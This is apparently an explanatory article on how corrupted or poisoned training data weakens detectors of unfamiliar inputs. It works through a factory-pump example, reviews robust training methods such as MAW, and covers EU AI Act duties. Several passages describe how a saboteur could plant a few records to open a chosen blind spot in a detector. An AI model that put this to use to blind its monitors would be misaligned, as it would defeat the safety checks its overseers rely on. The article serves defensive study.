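# Detecting unfamiliar inputs when the training data is corrupted

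## What a detector of unfamiliar inputs learns, and how its training data gets corrupted

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising when a machine-learning system has received an input unlike its training data. The system can then decline to answer or pass the case to a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to the driver when it meets an object it never saw in training. Without such a check, a classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it knows, often with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

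A *familiar* input, also called in-distribution, nominal or an inlier, comes from the distribution that the developers meant the system to learn. An *unfamiliar* input, also called out-of-distribution (OOD), novel or an outlier, comes from any other distribution. A *detector* is a rule that scores each input for unfamiliarity and flags it when the score passes a threshold.

Suppose an engineer wants to detect faults in a factory pump. Sensors measure its temperature, vibration and power draw, and a program condenses each hour of running into one record. The engineer trains a detector on several months of records from a period when the pump seemed healthy. These records are the *normal pool*, the training examples that the engineer presumes are familiar. The engineer has few examples of faults, and the next fault may resemble none of them, so the detector has to model normal running and treat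 departures from it as suspect.

Some departures matter more than others. A bearing failure of a kind nobody has recorded is a new sort of event, which Yang and colleagues call a semantic shift. A replacement sensor that reads two degrees high produces a covariate shift, because it changes the readings but not the pump's condition. Most researchers working on out-of-distribution detection aim to detect new sorts of event and expect the model to cope with changes like the new sensor.

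### Detectors that model the normal pool

One way to build the pump's detector is to model the pool directly. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as a point that has low probability under the distribution of normal behaviour. If p_in is the probability density of familiar inputs, the unfamiliar region is the set of inputs x for which p_in(x) ≤ τ, for some small threshold τ. Nobody knows p_in for a real pump, so every method must estimate that region from the pool, and the methods differ mainly in how much else they estimate.

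Density methods estimate more than any other kind of detector, because they model the probability density everywhere. Kernel density estimation puts a small bump of probability on each training record and adds the bumps up. A record's score is high where the total is low. Estimating the full density takes a lot of data, though the detector only needs the boundary where the density crosses a threshold.

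Distance methods measure how far a new record lies from its nearest neighbours in the pool, without modelling the full distribution. A refinement called the local outlier factor compares the density around a record with the density around its neighbours. This helps if the pump has one tightly regulated mode and one loose one, because a distance that is normal in the loose mode would be suspicious in the tight one.

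A boundary method, such as the one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around most of the pool and estimates nothing inside it. Reconstruction methods instead use a model such as an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it approximately. Training on the pool makes the network good at reconstructing familiar records, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar one. Ruff and colleagues point out that this inference can fail because some anomalies also reconstruct well.

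Every method fits whatever its training data contains. *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2023) reviews the standard boundary, density and reconstruction methods and notes that they need training data free of abnormal examples, which is hard to get in practice.

### Detectors that read a trained classifier

The factory often already has a classifier, such as a network that sorts each hour into one of four known states: idling, normal load, heavy load and clogged filter. A *post-hoc detector* computes its score from this network without retraining it, which is useful in production, where retraining can be too expensive. A clogged filter now counts as familiar because it is one of the four states, and the detector should flag hours that belong to none of them.

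For an input x, the network first computes a list of internal numbers, the features h(x). From these it computes one number per class, the logit f_i(x), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_i(x) = exp(f_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability:

MSP(x) = max_i p_i(x)

A low maximum softmax probability (MSP) suggests an unfamiliar input. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) uses this score, among others, to find new faults, and flags an input when −MSP(x) exceeds a threshold.

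Softmax throws something away, however. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. An hour with logits (10, 2, 1, 0) and an hour with logits (5, −3, −4, −5) both get a maximum probability of about 0.9995, although the network responded much more strongly to one than to the other. The energy score keeps that difference. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

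E(x) = −T · log Σ_i exp(f_i(x)/T)

where T is a constant called the temperature. With T = 1 the two hours have energies of about −10 and −5, and the higher energy marks the less familiar input. Liu and colleagues show the same effect on real images. Their network had learned to classify the small photographs of a standard dataset, CIFAR-10. It gave one such photograph a confidence of 1.0 and gave an image from SVHN, a collection of house numbers, a confidence of 0.99. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

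The Mahalanobis score uses the features instead of the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take the training records that carry the label c and average their features to get a class mean μ_c. They also compute one covariance matrix S, shared by all classes, which describes how features vary around their class means. The distance from a new input to the nearest class is then

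D(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Multiplying by the inverse of S makes a departure count for more in directions where familiar records barely vary. (Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front, so that a high value means familiar.)

Newer detectors mostly elaborate on these ideas. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) still sorts the common post-hoc methods into feature-based and logit-based ones, and finds that simple scores such as the maximum softmax probability remain highly competitive.

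### From a score to a decision

The pump's operator needs a yes or a no, so the detector needs a threshold. The usual method, which Liu and colleagues follow, is to choose a threshold at which the detector accepts a high share of held-out familiar examples, often 95%. These examples form the *reference set*, or calibration set. A *false alarm* is a familiar input that the detector flags, and a *miss* is an unfamiliar input that it lets through. A stricter threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

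Suppose the engineer holds back twenty healthy hours, and the detector scores them 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. To accept 19 of them, or 95%, the detector must flag only scores above 19. Later the pump runs for another twenty healthy hours, which happen to get the same scores, and for four hours with a new fault, which score 12.5, 19.5, 25 and 30. The detector catches three of the faulty hours, misses the one that scored 12.5, and raises a false alarm on the healthy hour that scored 20.

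Papers mostly report two summary numbers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. In the example, 4 faulty hours and 20 healthy hours make 80 pairs. The faulty hours outscore 12, 19, 20 and 20 healthy hours, 71 in all, so the AUROC is 71/80, or about 89%. FPR95 is usually the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. In the example, it accepts one of the four faulty hours, so FPR95 is 25%.

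The "FPR" in FPR95 stands for "false positive rate". Papers that report it usually treat *familiar* as the positive class, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the detector misses, not a false alarm. Lee and colleagues instead report the share of unfamiliar inputs caught at the same threshold, which is 100% minus FPR95. In one of their comparisons, this share rose from 45.6% with an earlier method to 90.9% with theirs, so FPR95 fell from 54.4% to 9.1%.

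The two measures can also rank two scores differently. Liu and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network on six collections of unfamiliar images. Replacing the softmax score with energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On the house numbers alone, FPR95 improved and AUROC got slightly worse. Neither measure depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If ten hours in 10,000 are unfamiliar, a threshold that accepts 95% of healthy hours produces about 500 false alarms and at most ten correct ones.

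### Three places where corruption enters

All of this relies on records that somebody judged to be correct, and that judgement can be wrong about the class labels, the normal pool or the reference set.

*Label noise* means that a record is familiar but its class is wrong, as when a technician marks an hour of heavy load as "clogged filter". Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trace such errors to inattention, mis-clicks, limited expertise, crowdsourcing and automated annotation. In simulations, researchers often flip labels at one constant rate, or at a rate that varies by class. Real mistakes also depend on the individual example, since an hour on the border between normal and heavy load is easier to mislabel. The error rate varies a great deal with how people collect the labels. In a version of CIFAR-10 where three people relabelled each image,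 9% of labels were wrong under majority vote, and 40% were wrong when the worst of the three labels was used.

Label noise of this kind does not change the distribution of sensor readings, so it does not affect a density model or an autoencoder that uses no labels. It affects post-hoc detectors through the classifier's weights. It also affects the Mahalanobis score through the class means, because each mean is an average over all records with that label, including mislabeled ones.

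*Contamination* is the presence of unfamiliar examples in data presumed familiar. Ruff and colleagues describe more or less the pump's case: a machine may have begun to degrade, unnoticed, while somebody was collecting the "healthy" data. The standard description is a mixture that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964:

P = (1 − e) P_in + e P_out

P_in is the distribution of familiar inputs, P_out is any other distribution, and e is the contamination rate. Each record in the pool comes from P_in with probability 1 − e and from P_out with probability e. If e is 2% and the pool holds 1,000 hours, about 20 of them come from a worn pump, and they aren't labeled. The training procedure has access only to the mixture, P, so a cluster of worn-pump hours can make a region look normal even though p_in, the density of P_in, is close to zero there.

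Huber's model puts no limit on what P_out looks like, so it may be scattered glitches or a single recurring fault. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, states that because of this generality, no method can converge on the true parameters if the contamination rate stays constant, however much data it gets. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, works through the simplest case, under a somewhat harsher model than Huber's. For a bell curve of known width, the median of n records typically lands within a constant multiple of 1/√n + e of the true centre, and no estimator improves on that rate. Ten more years of pump records would shrink 1/√n but would not change e.

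Damaged measurements are a separate problem. A noisy sensor adds random error to every record, including healthy ones, which widens the region that the data covers.

The reference set usually comes from the same months as the pool, so the same worn-pump hours can get into it. If two of the twenty reference hours came from a worn pump and scored 26 and 31, replacing the hours that scored 1 and 2, accepting nineteen out of twenty would put the threshold at 26. The detector would then miss three of the four faulty hours instead of one. The false alarm would also disappear, so the monitor would seem to the operator to have improved. AUROC would still be 89% because the ranking of the scores would not change, and a benchmark's FPR95 would not change either if its threshold is set on clean test data. Conformal p-values also depend on the reference set, because they rank a new score among the reference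 scores.

Corruption can be an accident or an attack. Kamath's examples range from a data curator's errors to deliberate *poisoning*, which *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) defines as an adversary inserting malicious points into the training data to make the model worse. Huber's formula covers some attacks, since the adversary may choose any P_out. But *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) notes that Huber's adversary can only add points and must choose them without seeing the familiar ones. The *strong contamination* model drops both limits, letting the adversary inspect the whole sample and then replace any share e of it. A saboteur with access to the pump's log could replace the healthy hours from cold mornings with records of the fault they intend to cause. Accidental corruption has no such aim, but it is not necessarily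 random, since hours of wear on the same bearing tend to look alike.

### New inputs and old records

The engineer might try to find the worn-pump hours in the pool before training anything. This is *outlier detection*, which picks out the few observations that differ from the rest of a set already collected. *Novelty detection* fits a rule to one set of records and applies it to inputs that arrive later. According to Yang and colleagues, novelty detection defines normal by the training data, while outlier detection defines it by the majority of the observations. Usage varies, and Ruff and colleagues treat "anomaly", "outlier" and "novelty" as one thing because the methods are essentially the same.

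The difference between novelty detection and outlier detection still matters in practice. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, from the user guide of the widely used Python library scikit-learn, reserves "novelty detection" for training data without outliers. It says the library's outlier detectors assume that outliers lie in sparse regions and so cannot form a dense cluster. Novelties can, as long as the cluster lies where the clean training data is sparse. Forty nearly identical hours from one worn bearing form such a cluster. A detector trained on clean data could flag them, but an outlier detector run on the contaminated data might treat them as another operating mode.

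The pump's engineer has both a contaminated training pool and new inputs to judge. *Novelty Detection via Robust Variational Autoencoding* (Lai, Zou and Lerman, 2020) studies this combination. It gives the example of COVID-19 tests, which produce false positives and false negatives, so nobody can use them to assemble a pure group of patients to train on. Earlier work had mostly assumed clean training data or tested corrupted shares of 5% to 10%, while Lai and colleagues tested shares of up to 30%.

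## Why corrupted training data is a safety problem

Safety researchers have long wanted detectors of unfamiliar inputs to help a model detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early agenda that concentrated on practical machine learning, sets this as a goal for a model whose inputs start to come from a new distribution, along with often performing well on those inputs. In the agenda's examples, models fail to detect their own poor performance. A classifier gives a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody flags the case for human inspection, and a cleaning robot that has never come across pets tries to wash one with soap.

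Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, argue that powerful machine-learning systems will need the kind of caution applied to nuclear power plants and air traffic control. A detector can warn such a system's operators about a hazard, trigger a fail-safe policy, and flag the example for a person. Hendrycks and colleagues want detectors to cover misuse as well as accidents, because malicious users have a reason to try strategies that nobody has seen before. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists anomaly detectors among the tools for monitoring an AI system's inputs, outputs and internal workings. It reports that nearly all frontier AI systems now have some monitoring, but that monitors are imperfect and vulnerable to attack.

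In all of these plans, the other safeguards act only on inputs that the detector flags. If the pump's detector flags an hour, the classifier can abstain, the pump can drop to a safe speed and a technician can take a look. Suppose the technician recognises 90% of the faulty hours that the detector flags. The factory then deals with 90% of all faulty hours if the detector flags every one, but only about 10% if it flags 11% of them. Even a perfect technician would raise that only to 11%.

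The classifier may well fail on the same hours. If its training records include worn-pump hours labeled "normal load", it will tend to give later worn-pump hours that label too, and with high confidence. One fault in the data then causes both the main system and its backup to fail. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) points out that the assumptions behind a data-based system are contained in its datasets, and that out-of-distribution detection is a common way to check whether those assumptions hold. But a detector can only compare new inputs with the data it learned from, so errors in that data also make the check unreliable.

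### How a few bad records open a blind spot

A single sensor reading can show the mechanism. Suppose the reading is scaled so that healthy running follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1). A detector trained on clean data might flag anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. The healthy density at x = 3 is 0.0044, so this is the same as flagging any reading where the healthy density is below 0.0044. Now suppose a worn bearing gives readings of about 6, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The healthy density at 6 is about 0.000000006, so the clean detector easily flags the fault.

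Next, let 2% of the normal pool come from pumps with worn bearings. A flexible density model, such as a kernel density estimate with plenty of data, learns the mixture:

p(x) = 0.98 · N(x; 0, 1) + 0.02 · N(x; 6, 0.5²)

At x = 6 the first term is negligible and the second curve peaks at about 0.80, so p(6) is about 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016. That is more than three times the cutoff, so the model accepts a reading that the clean model rejects. The model accepts every reading between about 5.2 and 6.8, which covers 89% of the readings this fault will produce.

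A contamination rate much lower than 2% would be enough, because the density at 6 passes the cutoff at about 0.56%, or six records in a thousand. If the bad records cluster more tightly, with a standard deviation of 0.1, one record in 900 is enough. Real density estimates blur such small clusters, so in practice it would take more bad records. A saboteur who can add records to the log can also choose where the detector has a blind spot.

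A stricter cutoff gives some protection. If the engineer flags everything beyond 1.96 standard deviations, and so accepts only 95% of healthy readings, the model still catches the worn bearing until contamination reaches about 7.3%. But the stricter cutoff also causes more false alarms. In a year of hourly readings from one pump (8,760 in total), it would flag about 438 healthy ones, compared with 24 under the three-sigma rule. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms cause alarm fatigue, so operators have a good reason to prefer the looser cutoff, even though it fails at lower levels of contamination.

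A more rigid model fails differently. Suppose the engineer fits one bell curve to the whole pool by the usual method, which takes the average and the standard deviation of all the records. At 2% contamination the mean is 0.02 × 6 = 0.12. The variance is

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.25 + 0.02 × 0.98 × 6² ≈ 1.69

which gives a standard deviation of 1.30. The three-sigma rule now flags readings above 0.12 + 3 × 1.30, or about 4.0. It still catches the worn bearing at 6, but it accepts a reading of 3.5, which the clean detector would have flagged. A different fault, one that never appeared in the pool, could produce that reading.

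At 10% contamination the mean rises to 0.6 and the standard deviation to 2.04, so the upper limit is about 6.7 and the model accepts 6 as well. The outliers inflate the estimate of normal spread so much that they no longer stand out against it, an effect statisticians call masking. In this example, the model starts accepting a reading of 6 once contamination reaches about 7.5%.

| Detector | Readings it accepts | Reading of 3.5 | Reading of 6 |
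|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | −3 to 3 | flags | flags |
| Flexible density model, 2% contamination | −3 to 3 and 5.2 to 6.8 | flags | accepts |
| Single bell curve, 2% contamination | −3.8 to 4.0 | accepts | flags |
| Single bell curve, 10% contamination | −5.5 to 6.7 | accepts | accepts |

The single curve moves so far because maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, penalises a model for every record to which it gives a low probability. Under the healthy curve N(0, 1), the penalty is x²/2, ignoring a constant that is the same for every record. A reading of 1 therefore adds 0.5 to the total and a reading of 6 adds 18. In a pool of 1,000 records, the 20 from worn bearings account for about 43% of the total penalty, and widening the curve is the most effective way to reduce it. *Robust Variational Autoencoder* (Akrami, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) simulates the same situation, with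 a tall peak of normal samples and a short peak of outliers, and its maximum-likelihood fit also shifts to take in the outliers.

Neural networks can have this problem too. Akrami and colleagues replaced 10% of a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits with images of random noise, then trained a variational autoencoder (a probabilistic autoencoder) on the result. The model learned to reconstruct both the digits and the noise. A detector based on reconstruction error would therefore have trouble recognising noise as unfamiliar, although a person would spot it at once.

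The arrangement of the bad records matters as much as their number. If the same 2% were spread evenly between −20 and 20, as random glitches might be, they would add a density of only 0.0005 at any point. That is far below the cutoff, so the flexible model would still flag the worn bearing. The single curve would get worse, because its standard deviation would rise to 1.91 and it would accept readings up to 5.7. In *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data*, a benchmark on industrial data, Donné, Davis and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the effect of contamination depends on the structure of the anomalies as well as their share. For a flexible detector, the worry is recurring faults, which are common in machinery. Donné and colleagues describe how a model can learn the early stages of gradual wear as normal, and then respond weakly to the later stages, when a warning would matter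 most.

### Why nobody notices

An engineer would normally test the detector on held-out records, but these tend to come from the same log and contain the same mistakes. Suppose the engineer holds back 10,000 hours that the log lists as healthy, of which 200 actually come from worn pumps. The clean detector raises about 226 alarms, 26 on healthy hours and 200 on worn ones. The flexible model with 2% contamination raises about 49, of which 22 are on worn hours. Since the log lists every hour as healthy, the engineer counts every alarm as false. The clean detector therefore appears to have a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, and the contaminated one a rate of 0.5%. Based on these rates, the engineer would choose the contaminated detector, which misses most of the worn hours.

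Daily operation does little to correct the mistake. When a false alarm sends a technician to a healthy pump, the technician complains, but a missed fault looks like an uneventful hour until the bearing fails. If the engineer retrains the detector every year on the hours it accepted as normal, the missed hours enter the new training data and make the detector more likely to miss similar faults.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that safety checks that depend on trained models "may fail silently and unpredictably" when real-world data differs enough from their training data. Its example is a robot that relies on its visual system to judge whether a route is clear. An out-of-distribution detector is supposed to catch such failures, but it can also fail silently if its training data is contaminated, and there is usually no second detector to catch that.

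One way to limit the damage is to test the detector on known faults. If the engineer has even a few hours of data from a pump that somebody took apart and found to be worn, running the detector on that data would immediately expose the blind spot at 6. But this only works for faults the engineer already has on record, and the detector is meant to catch faults nobody has seen. Testing it on data from a worn bearing, for example, doesn't show whether data from a cracked impeller also got into the pool.

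The other safeguard is a check that doesn't learn from data, such as a rule that stops the pump above 90 degrees. Corrupted records can't change that limit. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, calls traditional monitors like this indispensable even in systems that use machine learning. It also explains that they apply simple rules to quantities such as speed or distance, and struggle with raw signals such as the pixels of an image. Nobody can write down a safe range for every pixel of a car's camera. Corrupted training data is therefore most dangerous in perception systems, where a learned detector may be the only one available.

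### How dirty real data is

Donné and colleagues list several ways in which abnormal records get into supposedly normal industrial data. Labels are scarce, maintenance logs are imperfect, and a fault may be developing before anyone detects it. For example, a log that shows when a technician replaced a bearing doesn't show when the bearing began to wear. Operating conditions also change, sensors go wrong and communication links drop out. Most of these problems are ordinary in a working factory, and careful staff can't remove them all.

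In medicine, the training pool often depends on a diagnostic test, whose errors contaminate it. The contamination rate depends on the test's accuracy, how common the disease is, and which group the detector is meant to treat as familiar. Suppose 10% of a population has a disease, and a test detects 80% of cases and correctly clears 95% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, 20 sick and 855 healthy people test negative, so a "healthy" pool built from the negative results is 2.3% contaminated. If researchers instead want a pool of confirmed patients, as in the COVID-19 example from Lai and colleagues, the positive results include 80 sick and 45 healthy people, so the pool is 36% contaminated.

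Wrong class labels are easier to measure than contamination, because several people can relabel the same image and compare their answers. The error rates of 9% and 40% for CIFAR-10 came from this kind of relabelling, even though most people can identify the things in its photographs, such as cats and lorries. Labels scraped automatically from the text around an image on a web page can also be wrong because the text may not describe the image.

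Measured rates of contamination are much harder to find. Akrami and colleagues state that mislabelled data, anomalies and outliers sometimes make up as much as 10% of a training set, but they take that figure from earlier work, and it combines different kinds of corruption. In most studies of contaminated detectors, the experimenters chose the rates. Among the earlier studies that Donné and colleagues compare, one covers rates from 0.1% to 31.6%, another, on ship propulsion, covers 5% to 50%, and a third, on machines that wear out gradually, has degraded records making up 63% to 76% of the training data. These chosen rates are weak evidence about any particular factory, where Donné and colleagues say the fraction is unknown.

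Checking the training data for contamination also takes a lot of expert work. Suppose an expert inspects 500 randomly chosen hours from the pump's normal pool, makes no mistakes and finds no hours with a worn bearing. By a standard rule of thumb, this rules out contamination rates above about 0.6% with 95% confidence. But in the example above, a rate of 0.56% was enough for the flexible model to accept the worn bearing. A clean audit of that size would therefore be reassuring about the single bell curve, but the flexible model could still have learned to accept worn bearings.

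### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers accidental and deliberate corruption of training data in separate articles. Both apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as biometrics, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products.

The European Commission's current text of *Article 10* requires the data that developers use to train, validate and test a system to be relevant to its purpose and sufficiently representative of the conditions of its use. The data must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible", a qualification that the Commission's non-binding summary omits. Developers must manage how they collect, label and clean the data, and identify gaps that would prevent compliance. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measures, so an auditor can question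 an assumption such as "all of these hours are healthy". Recital 67, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, makes clear that the standard extends to the labels. Because the article covers validation and testing data, it seems to apply to a detector's reference set as well as its normal pool.

The European Commission's text of *Article 15*, which covers robustness and security, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after its release, the developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs, which is close to the problem of retraining on accepted hours. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that try to manipulate the training data, which the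 article calls poisoning.

Neither article sets a maximum contamination rate or requires anybody to test a detector on contaminated data. A developer must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but a figure from a contaminated test set could be too favourable, as the 0.5% false-alarm rate was. Under Article 15, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and much of the articles' practical effect will depend on these. The wording about errors is realistic, since nobody can promise a perfect dataset, but a developer who does everything reasonable to clean the data can still be left with the six bad records in a thousand that open a blind spot.

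These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. A type of system already on the market before its date can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The Omnibus also lets systems that meet certain conditions under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act count as satisfying the cybersecurity part of Article 15, which includes the rule on poisoning.

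The pump's monitor would probably be regulated differently, because the Omnibus removes machinery from the direct scope of Articles 10 and 15. It requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The monitor is a safety component if its purpose is to stop the pump before it injures somebody. If the factory uses it only to schedule maintenance more efficiently, and its failure would endanger nobody, it is not a safety component, and the requirements for high-risk systems would not cover its training data.

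## The view that training can be made robust to corruption

The engineer can never be sure that no bad hours remain in the pump's log, so many researchers instead change the training so that the detector learns the familiar majority and mostly ignores the rest.

The simplest version comes from classical statistics. In the earlier example, 10% of the pump's readings came from worn bearings, and a bell curve fitted with the mean and standard deviation accepted readings up to 6.7, including the worn bearing's typical reading of 6. The engineer can instead fit the curve with the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the readings from their own median. Dividing the MAD by 0.6745 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation. On the same contaminated pool, the median is 0.14 and the rescaled MAD is 1.15, so the three-sigma rule flags readings above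 about 3.6. The detector catches the worn bearing again without the engineer having to identify any bad records.

This works because healthy readings are the majority and form a single cluster. It doesn't help the flexible density model, which had learned a separate bump at 6. One median and one spread also can't describe a photograph. Training a neural network that learns many patterns from the pool requires another way to identify which of them belong to the majority.

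### A model with a part to throw away

Researchers first made autoencoders robust by borrowing from linear statistics, where Lai and colleagues distinguish two approaches. Robust principal component analysis splits a table of data into a simple part and a sparse part, which holds scattered wrong entries such as the readings from a vibration sensor that keeps cutting out. Robust subspace recovery handles whole records that don't belong, which is closer to the problem of the worn-pump hours. Lai, Zou and Lerman had already built an autoencoder on the second idea, with a layer that extracts the features of the majority and helps to reject outliers. However, they designed it to find outliers in an existing collection. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) are a natural choice for judging new inputs because they learn a distribution, but an ordinary VAE learns the contaminants' distribution too, as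 the experiment with handwritten digits and random noise showed.

Their 2020 method, Mixture Autoencoding with Wasserstein penalty (MAW), gives the contaminants their own part of the model and leaves that part out when judging new inputs. An encoder network reads a record x, and a further layer reduces the result to a short code z, with two dimensions by default. A VAE produces a distribution over codes, normally a single bell curve. MAW uses a mixture of two:

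z | x ~ η N(μ₁, Σ₁) + (1 − η) N(μ₂, Σ₂)

The component with mean μ₁ is meant for familiar records and has weight η = 5/6, and the one with mean μ₂ is meant for contaminants. The covariance Σ₁ has half the rank of Σ₂, so in two dimensions the familiar component spreads along a line while the contaminant component can spread across the whole plane. In practice, the software needs a small correction that thickens the line. The design relies on familiar records varying in only a few ways. Records from a healthy pump might meet this condition, since its temperature, vibration and power draw all rise and fall with the load.

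A decoder network D then turns codes back into records. Training tries to make two quantities small:

average of ‖x − D(z)‖, and W₁(q(z), p(z))

The first is the reconstruction error, which many autoencoders square. Squaring gives a few extreme records outsized influence, as they had on the single bell curve. MAW leaves the error unsquared, so badly reconstructed contaminants have less influence on the network.

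The second quantity measures the difference between q(z), the distribution of codes across the whole pool, and a standard bell curve p(z), called the prior. A VAE usually measures this difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is based on ratios of probabilities. MAW uses the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. An additional network estimates this distance during training.

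To judge a new input, MAW encodes it, draws five codes from the familiar component only, decodes them and compares the results with the input. If they are too dissimilar, it flags the input. For an hour from a worn pump, the decoded results should resemble a healthy hour, and MAW would flag the mismatch.

### Why the Wasserstein distance should help

Lai and colleagues support the choice of distance with a proof about a simplified problem, their Proposition 3.1. Both components and the prior have the same covariance Σ, and the means of the two components must stay a fixed distance ε apart. The task is to choose μ₁ and μ₂ to minimise

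η R(N(μ₁, Σ), N(μ₀, Σ)) + (1 − η) R(N(μ₂, Σ), N(μ₀, Σ))

where μ₀ is the mean of the prior, η is more than one half, and R is either the Wasserstein distance or the KL divergence. When the covariances are equal, the Wasserstein distance between two bell curves is just the distance between their means. The KL divergence is half the *squared* distance, measured in units that depend on Σ. With the Wasserstein distance, the best solution has μ₁ = μ₀, so the familiar component coincides exactly with the prior. With the KL divergence, the best solution only satisfies ημ₁ + (1 − η)μ₂ = μ₀, so the prior's mean matches the weighted average of both means.

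For example, take one dimension with Σ = 1, a prior centred at 0, η = 5/6, and means that are 6 apart. Put the familiar mean at −a and the unfamiliar mean at 6 − a. For a between 0 and 6, the Wasserstein cost is

(5/6)a + (1/6)(6 − a) = 1 + (2/3)a

which is smallest at a = 0. The KL cost is

(5/12)a² + (1/12)(6 − a)²

which is smallest at a = 1. The KL divergence therefore moves the familiar component a full standard deviation away from where it should be, to make room for the contaminants at 5. This is the difference between a median and a mean again.

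The proposition leaves out much of MAW, however. It assumes that the second component represents the contaminants, whereas in MAW every record gets its own pair of components and the network receives no indication of which records are bad. The proposition also gives both components the same covariance, although MAW deliberately gives them different ranks. If the familiar component has a lower rank, the KL divergence from the prior is infinite, which is another argument against using that divergence, but Lai and colleagues could not analyse the Wasserstein-1 distance in that case.

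One of their experiments suggests that the proposition isn't the main reason MAW works. They varied the weight η from 0.1 to 0.9. When η is below one half, the argument in the proof reverses, so the *unfamiliar* component should end up at the prior. But accuracy changed only slightly over the whole range.

### How MAW performed

Lai and colleagues tested MAW on records of network connections, chest X-rays, photographs of objects and news articles. In each test they treated one class as familiar and mixed 10 to 50 examples of other classes into the training pool for every 100 familiar ones. At the highest setting, which they call 50%, a third of the pool was therefore contaminated. MAW did best of eight methods on the network records, the X-rays and the photographs. On the news articles, a neural detector called DSEBM did slightly better and a one-class support vector machine did about as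 well. MAW's accuracy fell steadily as contamination rose, so the method only partly protects against it.

They then replaced MAW's features one at a time with standard ones: squared error, KL divergence, equal ranks, a single bell curve, and covariances that ignore correlations. On the network records and the X-rays, every replacement reduced accuracy, and so did switching to an ordinary VAE. Longer codes also reduced accuracy, especially on the X-rays. This fits the idea that a model with little capacity has to use it to represent the majority of the training data.

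These results are encouraging but limited. Some of the pools were tiny, with 160 familiar X-rays and 100 familiar photographs, and the contaminants came from the same classes as the unfamiliar test images. Lai and colleagues also didn't test MAW on clean data, so their results don't show how much performance, if any, it loses there in exchange for robustness.

### Guessing which records are bad

Most later methods keep an existing detector and change how much each training record counts. *Latent outlier exposure*, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to infer the missing labels. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, describe it as alternating between scoring the records and inferring their labels. The current detector scores every record in the pool, and the highest-scoring ones get the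 label y = 1, for "presumed anomaly". The detector then trains on all the records, with different losses for the two groups:

Σ_i [(1 − y_i) L_normal(x_i) + y_i L_anomaly(x_i)]

The first loss trains the detector to accept a record and the second trains it to reject one, so the suspected contaminants serve as examples of what to flag.

The engineer must choose in advance what share of the pool to label as anomalies. Without that constraint, training can produce a useless result, such as labeling every record normal. If 20 of the pump's 1,000 hours are bad and the engineer guesses 10%, the method will train the detector to reject at least 80 healthy hours. If the engineer guesses 1%, at least 10 worn-pump hours will still be labeled normal. The engineer can't read the true rate directly from the data, because unusual healthy hours can look like contaminants.

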